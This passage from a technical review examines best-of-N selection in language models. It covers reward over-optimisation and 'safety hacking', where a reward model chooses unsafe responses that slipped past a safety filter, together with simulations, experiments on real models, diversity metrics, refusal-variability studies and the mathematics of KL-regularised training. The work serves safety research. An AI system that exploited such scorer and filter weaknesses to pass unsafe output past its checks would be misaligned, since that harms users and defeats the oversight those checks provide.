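$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

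where $K$ is the permitted divergence and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, further selection cannot raise the bound. For best-of-N, this means that the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to $M$.

Their experiments fit this well. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each to select from up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest reward model, the peak true reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992, although plain $\log M$ did almost as well at 0.990. Both fits imply that the benefit of adding training data diminishes quickly. SRR's training sets came from only 50 prompts per benchmark, so they may not support selection from very large pools. This is an extrapolation, since SRR is a different kind of scorer with a different task.

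*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-$N$ to an auction, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. It also states a theorem that, as $N$ grows, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. A developer could then look for the turning point and stop increasing $N$ there.

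The theorem seems too general as stated. Suppose the only safe responses are those that the scorer places between the 50th and 90th percentiles, plus those in its top 0.1%. The chance of returning a safe response is

$$0.9^N - 0.5^N + 1 - 0.999^N$$

This is 40% at $N = 1$, 61% at $N = 3$, 5% at $N = 50$ and 99% at $N = 5{,}000$, so it rises, falls and rises again. Such a pattern is contrived, and a single peak is probably more usual. Still, a developer who tests a ranker with up to 50 candidates can't be sure what will happen with 500.

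The decline can be large. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a 3B Llama model answer reasoning questions and used an open reward model to choose among the answers. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On BIG-Bench Hard, which contains more varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

### When a reward model chooses among filtered responses

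The closest evidence on safety comes from a common setup in which a safety filter rejects some candidates and a reward model picks the best of the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how the errors of the two can combine. The filter wrongly accepts a few unsafe responses, and the reward model may then give exactly those the highest scores. They call it safety hacking when the system returns an unsafe response that passed the filter.

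Their analysis depends on the upper tails of the reward scores. For any threshold $t$, let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the probability that one sampled response is safe, passes the filter and scores above $t$. Let $\Psi_B(t)$ be the same probability for an unsafe response. With $N$ independent samples, the probability of safety hacking is at least

$$(1-\Psi_A)^N - (1-\Psi_A-\Psi_B)^N$$

and at most

$$1 - (1-\Psi_B)^N + (1-\Psi_A-\Psi_B)^N$$

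The lower bound is the probability that no accepted safe response scores above the threshold while at least one accepted unsafe response does, in which case an unsafe one must win. The upper bound comes from the opposite case, where a safe response scores above the threshold and no unsafe one does, so a safe one must win. Both bounds hold at every threshold, and choosing the threshold separately for each can make them as tight as possible.

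Suppose 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe response can. The chance of choosing an unsafe response from $N$ samples is then at least $1 - 0.99^N$, which is 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500.

The unsafe responses don't need to outscore every possible safe one. Wachi and colleagues prove that safety hacking becomes certain in the limit if some rising threshold $t_N$ satisfies

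$$N\,\Psi_A(t_N) \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad N\,\Psi_B(t_N) \to \infty$$

These products are the expected numbers of safe and unsafe responses above the threshold. The condition holds, for instance, when the reward model's overestimates follow bell curves and vary more for unsafe responses than for safe ones.

A filter and a reward model can be accurate on average and still make an unsafe choice more likely as the pool grows. Consider a generator with two possible responses, one safe and one unsafe, where the unsafe one has probability $\varepsilon$. The filter accepts both, and the reward model scores the unsafe one slightly higher. The root-mean-square errors of the filter and the reward model both shrink in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so they can be arbitrarily small. The system still returns the unsafe response whenever it appears in the pool, which happens with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$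 for a pool of $N$ samples. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 3,000 samples, this probability is 95%.

The proofs don't require the second scorer to measure reward, so the same bounds apply to a pure safety ranker such as SRR if the filter accepts everything and the score is a safety score. The second ranker in the table at the start of this section meets the condition for the limit, so with enough candidates it would almost always return an unsafe response. A well-trained safety ranker should give its highest scores to safe responses, but high accuracy at comparing pairs of responses doesn't guarantee this.

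#### A simulated case

Wachi and colleagues illustrate the theory with a simulation that has three classes of response:

| Class | Share of samples | Filter | True reward | Spread of reward errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 39% | accepts | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe | 1% | accepts | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Other | 60% | rejects | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The share of returned responses that are unsafe rises from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192 samples, and the average true reward falls from 0.79 to 0.20.

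By a rough calculation, a pool of 100 contains about 39 accepted safe responses and one accepted unsafe response. The best safe response scores around 1.2, and the unsafe one beats it about 15% of the time. A pool of 8,192 contains about 3,200 accepted safe responses and 80 accepted unsafe ones. The best safe response now scores near 1.5, while the best unsafe one typically scores around 2.6.

Picking at random among the accepted responses kept the unsafe share near its starting level, so having more unsafe responses in the pool doesn't by itself explain the rise. Giving both accepted classes the same spread of errors reversed the effect, and unsafe selections fell to zero by $N = 32$. With an intermediate spread of 0.6 for the unsafe class, unsafe selections reached 70% at 8,192 samples.

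### The test on language models

The simulation's error spreads are assumptions, so the experiment on real responses matters more. Wachi and colleagues took 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests and sampled 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard, using a strict threshold that accepted only safety scores of at least 0.95. They then used a classifier from the HarmBench project to determine which accepted responses were actually unsafe.

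They then compared two reward models, Beaver and Skywork, on the same candidates with the same filter decisions and labels. An unsafe selection can happen in two ways. Either the pool has no accepted safe response, or it has one and an unsafe response outscores it. The table gives the share of returned responses, leaving out pools where the filter rejected everything. Rounding explains why the columns don't add up exactly:

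| | One sample | 256 samples, Beaver | 256 samples, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe response among those accepted | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Unsafe response outscored a safe one | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| All unsafe selections | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

Larger pools almost eliminated the first kind of failure, as expected from the selection ceiling, but introduced the second kind, which cannot occur with a single sample. The new failures outnumbered those avoided with Beaver but not with Skywork. Among accepted responses, the unsafe ones had the heavier upper tail under Beaver, while the safe ones did under Skywork, as the theory requires.

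As the pool grew, the scores from Beaver, the reward model, kept improving, but a separate judge, GPT-5 mini, gave the chosen responses worse ratings for safety and helpfulness combined. A developer who monitored only Beaver's scores would have missed the decline.

Replacing the Llama Guard filter with ShieldGemma gave a similar pattern with Beaver. Unsafe selections rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, while the share from pools with no accepted safe response fell from 12.1% to 1.0%. When a pool had accepted responses of both kinds, an unsafe one scored highest 35% of the time. The overall rise is modest given standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, but the change in the kind of failure is clear.

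The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, and a reward model might favour safe responses that the classifier mislabels as harmful. This could distort the absolute rates, but it is less likely to explain the whole difference between Beaver and Skywork, since both chose among the same responses with the same labels.

#### What follows for diversity

The experiment varies the number of samples, not their diversity at a fixed number. Its final scorer measures reward, whereas SRR's measures safety. The results therefore don't show whether more diverse candidates would make SRR better or worse, but the two kinds of failure suggest what to look for.

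More variety at the same $N$ would help if it added safe responses to pools that otherwise had none. It could do harm if it added unusual unsafe responses that the ranker scores too highly. Raising the temperature might add both kinds. A pool of ten near-copies of one response offers some protection against over-optimisation, because the ranker has few different mistakes to make, but the best response in it will be little better than the rest.

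A direct test would keep the pool at, say, ten candidates, vary how diverse they are, and count the two kinds of failure separately.

### Selecting less aggressively

One way to reduce over-optimisation is to rely less on the top score. Soft best-of-N, one of the methods that Khalaf and colleagues study, picks response $i$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda r_i)$, where $r_i$ is its score. At $\lambda = 0$ the pick is random, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. In a synthetic test where the scorer was wrong only about its top 5% of responses, the best $\lambda$ gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N once the pool reached around 50 samples. Finding this $\lambda$ requires some responses with known true rewards, so for safety someone has to label a calibration set.

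The inference-time pessimism of Huang and colleagues uses a different weighting. Relative to the generator, it makes a response more or less likely by the factor

$$w = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r - c}{\beta}\right)$$

The cutoff $c$ is set so that the probabilities sum to one, and $\beta$ controls how cautious the method is. Because the factor grows only linearly with the score, a response with an extreme score can't completely dominate the selection. Extra samples mainly help the method approximate these target probabilities. For a fixed $\beta$, its performance guarantee therefore doesn't get worse as the pool grows, unlike the guarantee for best-of-N.

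Wachi and colleagues apply this weighting to the responses that pass the filter. Let $\kappa$ be the unsafe share of accepted responses, and let $C$ be the coverage coefficient of the system's final choices relative to a random accepted response. Then

$$\left|P(\text{unsafe}) - \kappa\right| \le \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$$

A random pick has $C = 1$ and is unsafe with probability $\kappa$. The pessimistic method keeps $C$ below $1 + s/\beta$, where $s$ is the range of the scores after clipping extreme values. This bound does not depend on the number of samples, but it can be very loose. In the simulated case with $\beta = 1$, it allows up to 34% unsafe selections, but the measured rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every pool size. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.02 made the method more like best-of-N and raised the rate at 8,192 samples to 15%.

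This approach limits how much selection can amplify the filter's mistakes, but it can't identify them. Unsafe responses that passed the filter remain in the pool, and the method may still favour them if their scores are high. If none of the accepted responses is safe, no selection rule can return a safe one. Caution can also make the results less safe when the scorer is good. With Skywork and 256 samples, the pessimistic method returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the top score.

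Yu and colleagues argue that limiting the whole distribution in this way is too conservative, and they penalise unusual responses individually instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's hidden states on ordinary responses from the generator. Its predictions are worse for responses unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from each response's score. On GSM8K, this raised peak accuracy from 79.3% to 82.6% and accuracy with 512 candidates from 71.5% to 81.1%.

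Choosing the most typical response without using the reward model worked nearly as well on GSM8K as combining the two, scoring 80.3% at 512 candidates. On BIG-Bench Hard it worked much better, scoring 22.1% against 11.0% for the combination. Typical responses are evidently more likely to be correct on these reasoning tasks, but they may not be more likely to be safe. If a jailbreak gets a harmful answer nine times out of ten, the refusal is the unusual response. A penalty trained on responses to similar attacks could then lower the refusal's score, even though the ranker ought to choose it.

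## How varied sampled responses are

Most research on the variety of sampled responses measures differences in wording or meaning, not safety. A few studies send a model the same harmful prompt many times and count how often it refuses. These studies are the best available guide to how often a ranker would have candidates that differ in safety.

### Four measures of variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses four common measures, each computed from all the responses to one prompt.

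Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) measures lexical diversity. An n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens. If the responses contain $T$ n-grams, of which $U$ are different, and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, then

$$\mathrm{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^T\right]}$$

The denominator is the average number of different items in $T$ random draws from the vocabulary, which adjusts for length. The final score is the average of the scores for runs of one to five tokens. Two copies of "I can't help with that" contain ten words, five of them different. With a large vocabulary the denominator is almost exactly 10, so the score for single words is 0.5. Changing the second copy to "Sorry, I won't assist you" raises the score to 0.9, although both responses are still refusals.

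Average embedding distance measures semantic diversity. A separate model turns each response into an embedding. The distance between two responses is one minus their cosine similarity, and the score is the average distance over all pairs. Suppose a pool has two refusals with a similarity of 0.9 and a lock-picking guide with a similarity of 0.4 to each. The three distances are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6, which average 0.43.

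The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of distinct responses. It puts them in a matrix, divides by the number of responses $K$ and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to one:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\!\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The score ranges from 1, when all the responses are identical, to $K$, when they are completely dissimilar. For the two refusals and the guide, the eigenvalues are about 0.72, 0.24 and 0.03, and the score is 2.0, which matches the intuition that the pool contains two kinds of response.

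The fourth measure detects contradictions, which embeddings can miss. A classifier estimates the probability that one response implies another and the probability that it contradicts the other. The similarity of a pair is the first probability minus the second, averaged over both directions, and the score is one minus the average similarity. The score is near 0 when the responses imply each other, near 1 when they are unrelated and above 1 when they mostly conflict. If one response says a landlord may always let you into the flat and another says a landlord never may, the classifier might put the probability of contradiction at 0.9 and of implication at 0.05, which would give a score of 1.85.

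None of these metrics measures verdict diversity. The two near-identical explanations of how locks work might have an embedding distance of 0.02 and a Vendi score of 1.06, but they form a mixed pool because only one names the tool for a particular door.

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) use a more general measure, the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent responses to a prompt match. The researcher decides what counts as a match, so the measure can be adapted to safety verdicts. If two responses match when they have the same verdict, the collision probability is the chance that a pool of two is not mixed.

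### Variety before and after post-training

Karouzos and colleagues applied the four measures to Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage of training. They compared 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model. Three belong to the Think line, which reasons in writing before it answers, and three to the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines went through supervised fine-tuning on example responses, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The other six checkpoints, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

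The 15 tasks include summarisation, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values, but no set of harmful requests. Each model gave 16 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.6, and the researchers removed any written reasoning before measuring variety. The table gives averages over the tasks, leaving out the programming tasks for the contradiction score:

| Measure | Base | Think, final | Instruct, final |
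|---|---|---|---|
| Average embedding distance | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Vendi score (maximum 16) | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Contradiction score | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| EAD | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

By the Vendi score, 16 responses from either assistant amount to fewer than two distinct ones. Lexical diversity rose on ten of the tasks and fell on five. On story writing, the Think line's lexical diversity, measured by EAD, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

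Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the assistants express much the same content in varied wording. This is probably right, but EAD exaggerates the contrast. EAD pools all the text, so a base model that repeats itself within a single story also gets a low score. Some of the rise in EAD may come from less repetition within each response rather than more variation between responses.

The two lines lost semantic diversity at different stages. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance:

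| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Instruct line started from the Think model after Think's supervised fine-tuning, so the first diversity figure for Instruct includes a partial recovery. On the median task, training on broader data restored 40% of the diversity that the earlier fine-tuning had removed. RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but its models solved only 50–61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K in one attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

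Sampling temperature doesn't explain the gap between the base model and the assistants. The base model's embedding distance was 0.37 at its recommended temperature of 1.0, not much higher than the 0.32 at 0.6.

#### Suppressing the reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think models give similar answers because their reasoning reaches the same conclusion each time. They inserted an empty reasoning section, so that the models had to answer at once. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93% to 75%, but the answers did not become more varied. The researchers infer that training built the loss of variety into the model's weights.

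In their summary, they go further and claim that diversity did not recover at all on any task, which doesn't fit the per-task results. On the three summarisation tasks, embedding distance roughly doubled. For summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Quality fell sharply on the same tasks, so much of the added variety may consist of bad summaries. On the other twelve tasks, the average distance was 0.12 with or without reasoning, which supports the main conclusion.

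#### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

A model's responses can become less varied because it makes fewer mistakes, which is the purpose of training, or because it gives fewer kinds of good answer. Karouzos and colleagues separate these causes on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring embedding distance among all responses and then among only the correct ones.

On GSM8K, the distance among all responses fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model. Among correct responses, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050. The second drop is about 70% of the first, so most of the lost variety on this task was among correct answers. The paper's own estimates for mathematics are somewhat lower, at 57–64%. Across tasks, its estimates range from 83% on instruction following to under 10% on one programming benchmark, where nearly all the lost variety was in wrong answers. On another programming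 benchmark, the estimate is 38%.

For safety, the equivalent of removing errors is removing unsafe responses, which makes the ranker less necessary.

The same data show what narrowing did to the selection ceiling. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of problems solved with one response, and the second is the percentage for which at least one of 16 responses was correct:

| Task | Base | Think, final | Instruct, final |
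|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 50.0 / 75.6 | 76.8 / 78.8 | 70.8 / 81.2 |
| Instruction following | 44.7 / 74.1 | 78.7 / 91.7 | 82.1 / 89.3 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 23.9 / 54.0 | 44.1 / 58.0 | 37.8 / 53.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 10.0 / 28.5 | 8.6 / 19.3 | 8.1 / 19.6 |

Losing two-thirds of the semantic diversity rarely lowered the ceiling on accuracy, because individual responses were correct more often. TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, is the clear exception. On that benchmark, the assistants were no more accurate than the base model with one sample, and extra samples helped them less. A safety ranker faces a similar danger if post-training narrows a generator's responses to some attack without making them safer, because the pool then loses safe responses it might otherwise have had.

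Variety also affected which assistant solved more problems when given several responses. On a second programming benchmark, HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of problems with one response and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 responses, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think solved 95.7%.

### Other evidence, for and against

Earlier studies also found that assistants give narrower responses. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced diversity in summarisation, both among responses to one prompt and across prompts. Skobelev and colleagues point out that the same study found no meaningful difference in diversity for instruction following. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found highly similar outputs across many model families and sizes.

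Narrowing can also affect which side a model takes, which is closer to a safety verdict than embedding distance. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a disagreement over cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable answers. Early in supervised fine-tuning, the models already chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics absent from the training data. Dierking and colleagues call this default collapse. With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly prompted to.

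Safety training is similarly one-sided because it favours refusing harmful requests, so it could make every response in a pool a refusal even when the wording varies. Dierking and colleagues did not test this. Their main measure records only which of the two answers has the higher probability, so it doesn't show how often repeated samples would disagree. A model that picks one side 55% of the time gets the same result as a model that always picks it.

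Some models give more varied responses than people do. Skobelev and colleagues divided each model's collision probability by that of human responses to the same prompts. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the humans. They tested four small assistants with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On survey questions, three had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, so their answers were less varied than people's. On programming problems, where a match depended on the structure of the code, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than programmers did. Fine-tuning on enough human responses brought ratios both above and below 1 closer to 1.

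Measured diversity also depends on which outputs are counted. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Shypula and colleagues (2025) in which preference-tuned models had more diversity among high-quality outputs, which can happen even when their outputs are less varied overall. Suppose a base model gives 16 different responses, three of them good, while an assistant gives 16 good responses of five kinds. The base model's responses are more varied, but the assistant gives five kinds of good response and the base model only three.

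### How often the safety verdict changes

Larsen provides the most detailed measurements. The four models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the 876 prompts are direct requests for harmful content without any jailbreak. The table gives the percentage of prompts whose responses did not all get the same label out of refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Each temperature column covers five responses, and the last column covers all twenty:

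| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Averaged over the models, 24.9% of prompts got differing labels across the twenty responses, but many of these differences involve partial compliance. With only two labels, safe and unsafe, the share falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as unsafe and to 11.4% if it counts as safe. Only these prompts would give a pool of twenty with both safe and unsafe responses.

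Most combinations of model and prompt without mixed responses hardly needed a ranker, because only 454 of the 3,504 combinations (13.0%) had even one fully compliant response. When partial compliance counts as safe, 11.4% of combinations were mixed and only about 1.6% got full compliance all twenty times. In nearly nine out of ten cases where a model ever complied fully, it also gave at least one safer response, so a good ranker with twenty candidates could usually have avoided full compliance. However, the twenty responses come from four temperatures, and a smaller pool at a single temperature would be mixed less often.

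Refusal rates also vary a lot between prompts in Larsen's data. At temperature 1, all five of Qwen 2.5 7B's responses got the same label for 77% of prompts. A uniform refusal rate of 95% could produce that much agreement, but the model's average refusal rate over all temperatures was only 81%. If it had refused every prompt at that average rate, labels would have been unanimous for only 36% of prompts. The unanimous labels must come mainly from prompts that the model nearly always or almost never refuses.

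If refusal rates across prompts follow a beta distribution, these figures imply a correlation of at least about 0.6 between two responses to the same prompt, which is at or above the top of the range Bay and Yearick measured for mathematics. At most about 30% of pools of ten responses would then contain both refusals and other responses, compared with 87% if every prompt had the same refusal rate.

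#### Where the changes concentrate

Verdicts changed most often on requests whose harmfulness is debatable. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses received the same verdict. By that definition, 89% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm.

Labels are also hardest to trust on these prompts. For the two generators that both judging models assessed, counting only the responses on which the judges agreed lowered the share of prompts with differing labels from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of that drop comes from removing judging errors, and some probably comes from removing real differences between borderline responses. A developer who collects naturally mixed pools from direct requests would therefore get many about copyright and few about the clearest harms.

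#### Prompts that the model normally refuses

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took prompts that a model refuses under greedy decoding and sampled ten responses to each. They tested seven models on 2,650 prompts, including harmless ones that sound dangerous.

At temperature 1.0, between 98.5% and 99.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses were coherent refusals, depending on the set of prompts, so at most about 15% of its pools of ten responses could contain anything else. At temperature 2.0, the share of refusals fell to about 92%. Across all seven models, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent response that was not a refusal.

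These figures are upper limits on how many pools contain both harmless and harmful responses, because a response that doesn't refuse may still be harmless. Even at temperature 2.0, only 0.7–1.4% of responses were harmful for prompts that a model answered harmlessly under greedy decoding.

#### Failure rates over many samples

Sampling more responses reveals rarer changes of verdict. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sampled four models up to 100 times on each of about 90 safety prompts. Every model had fewer failure-free prompts over many samples than over three, so some prompts that looked safe over three samples failed when sampled more.

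The averages depend on what counts as a failure. At temperature 0, 5.4% of Gemma 3N's responses were harmful, but 19.5% were failures if every failure to refuse counts. For GPT-OSS 20B, 1.3% were harmful, and including incoherent text raises the total to 7.8%. Temperature made little difference for three of the models. For GPT-OSS, failures fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at 0.8, although one would expect them to rise.

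Broadwater shows that models fail on some prompts only some of the time. But average failure rates can't show how many pools would be mixed, because that depends on how the failures are spread over the prompts.

#### Models that reason first

In reasoning models, some of the variation between responses to the same prompt comes from the reasoning written before the answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) scored how harmful each response was and measured the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt. The average standard deviations for four models were 0.212, 0.230, 0.105 and 0.045. When the researchers fixed the reasoning and resampled only the answer, the averages fell to 0.108, 0.118, 0.065 and 0.003.

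Holding the reasoning fixed removed roughly half of the spread or a little less for three of the models, and nearly all of it for the fourth. A system that samples ten answers from one chain of reasoning would therefore give a safety ranker less varied candidates than one that writes new reasoning for each answer.

This is consistent with the Olmo 3 result, in which suppressing the reasoning did not make most answers more varied. A model can give similar answers with and without reasoning on most prompts and still reach different verdicts on a few borderline requests because its chains of reasoning differ.

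### When similar responses share a verdict

Low semantic diversity guarantees that responses share a verdict only if they are all the same. Otherwise, it depends on which responses differ. Suppose a pool has nine similar refusals, 0.05 apart in embedding distance, and one set of lock-picking instructions at a distance of 0.6 from each refusal. The average distance is only 0.16. A pool of ten lawful suggestions could easily average 0.3, but only the first pool gives the ranker responses with different verdicts to choose between.

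The largest embedding distance between any two responses in the pool is a better measure than the average distance. A flat refusal and a full set of instructions differ greatly in meaning, so a pool in which every pair is close is unlikely to contain both. The method fails for borderline responses, where one added sentence can change the verdict while barely changing the embedding.

Two math solutions can share almost every step and still differ in the final number. On algebra, the final Instruct model's 16 responses to a problem were nearly the same by either measure, with an average embedding distance of 0.057 and a Vendi score of 1.4. A single response was correct 70.8% of the time, while at least one of the 16 was correct for 81.2% of problems, so at least 10% of the pools contained both right and wrong answers. Whether safe and unsafe responses are as close together probably depends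 on the request, and the studies of refusal don't report embedding distances for their pools.

Lexical diversity is an even weaker guide. Under greedy decoding, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 91 harmful prompts from one benchmark, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2.0, 43% of its responses differed from the greedy response within the first four tokens. But Howard and colleagues found that more than 93% of its responses to refused prompts from the same benchmark were still refusals.

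## Why post-training narrows the responses

A base model gives varied responses because it learned from varied text. Post-training then favours some responses over others, which reduces that variety. The cause could be the training objective, the data, or, for harmful requests, the way models learn to refuse.

### What the training objective asks for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the model as it was before this stage:

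$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty stronger. The distribution that maximises this objective has a simple form, where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Substituting this formula into the objective gives $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the objective is highest there.

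Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \exp\!\left(\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two responses, their rewards differ by 1, and $\beta = 0.1$. The optimal policy favours the better response by odds of $e^{10}$ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the odds would be 2.7 to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) that at $\beta = 0.001$, a commonly used value, a reward difference of 0.1 gives odds of more than $10^{43}$ to 1.

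If two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the reference model, whatever $\beta$ is. For example, if the reference model refuses four times as often as it makes a lawful suggestion, and both have the same reward, the optimal model would also refuse four times as often.

Rewards normally come from comparisons between responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share $p$ of raters prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, the reward difference is $\log(p/(1-p))$, and the exponential factor becomes

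$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove an equivalent result and show that it also holds for DPO. They put typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. For two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, the optimum gives the preferred one these probabilities:

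| Raters who prefer it | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Some of this sharpening is useful because favouring the majority helps to remove noise from the ratings. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement is probably noise. For example, if four in five raters recognise a response as unsafe, the model should not give it one time in five.

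Real assistants' responses can be about this concentrated. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for a uniformly random choice, models gave the same option in over 94% of calls. On some prompts the top option's logit led by more than 14, giving it odds of over a million to 1 at temperature 1 and about 1,100 to 1 at temperature 2. The paper traces this to post-training for instruction following, but that doesn't show which part of the training is responsible.

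### Is the KL penalty to blame?

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty. This seems odd at first, because a stronger penalty makes the optimum more varied, and removing it would leave all the probability on the highest-rewarded responses. Their complaint is that the penalty does two jobs:

$$-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$$

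The first term rewards entropy $H$, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, and the second rewards staying close to the reference model. Since $\beta$ controls both, developers can't strengthen the reward for variety without also strengthening the reward for staying close to the reference model.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the penalty prevents collapse. Its reasoning is that an exponential is never zero, so the optimum gives some probability to every response the reference model could produce. This prevents collapse only in a very weak sense, since a response with a probability of 1 in 22,000 would appear in about one in 2,200 pools of ten.

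GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the combination of rewards, reference probabilities and $\beta$. They argue that these factors matter more than reversing the direction of the KL penalty, a commonly proposed remedy. Their formula for the reversed penalty implies that the optimum in the example above would favour the better response by 20 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1, so the direction can matter a lot at a given $\beta$. But with the reversed penalty, the odds rise to about 2,000 to 1 at $\beta = 0.001$, and responses with equal rewards keep their original ratio.

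### How training can narrow responses further

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the problem arises even without a KL penalty. They consider a model that chooses among a few outcomes using a softmax and improves by gradient ascent on its average reward. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Then

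$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Outcomes that the model samples more often get more of the updates. If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, but one is more common, the gap between their probabilities widens.

Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 20% of the time and wrong answers the other 50%. A starts out 1.5 times as likely as B. Solving the equations shows that this ratio grows to 4.8 by the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, and to about 13 when they reach 0.1%.

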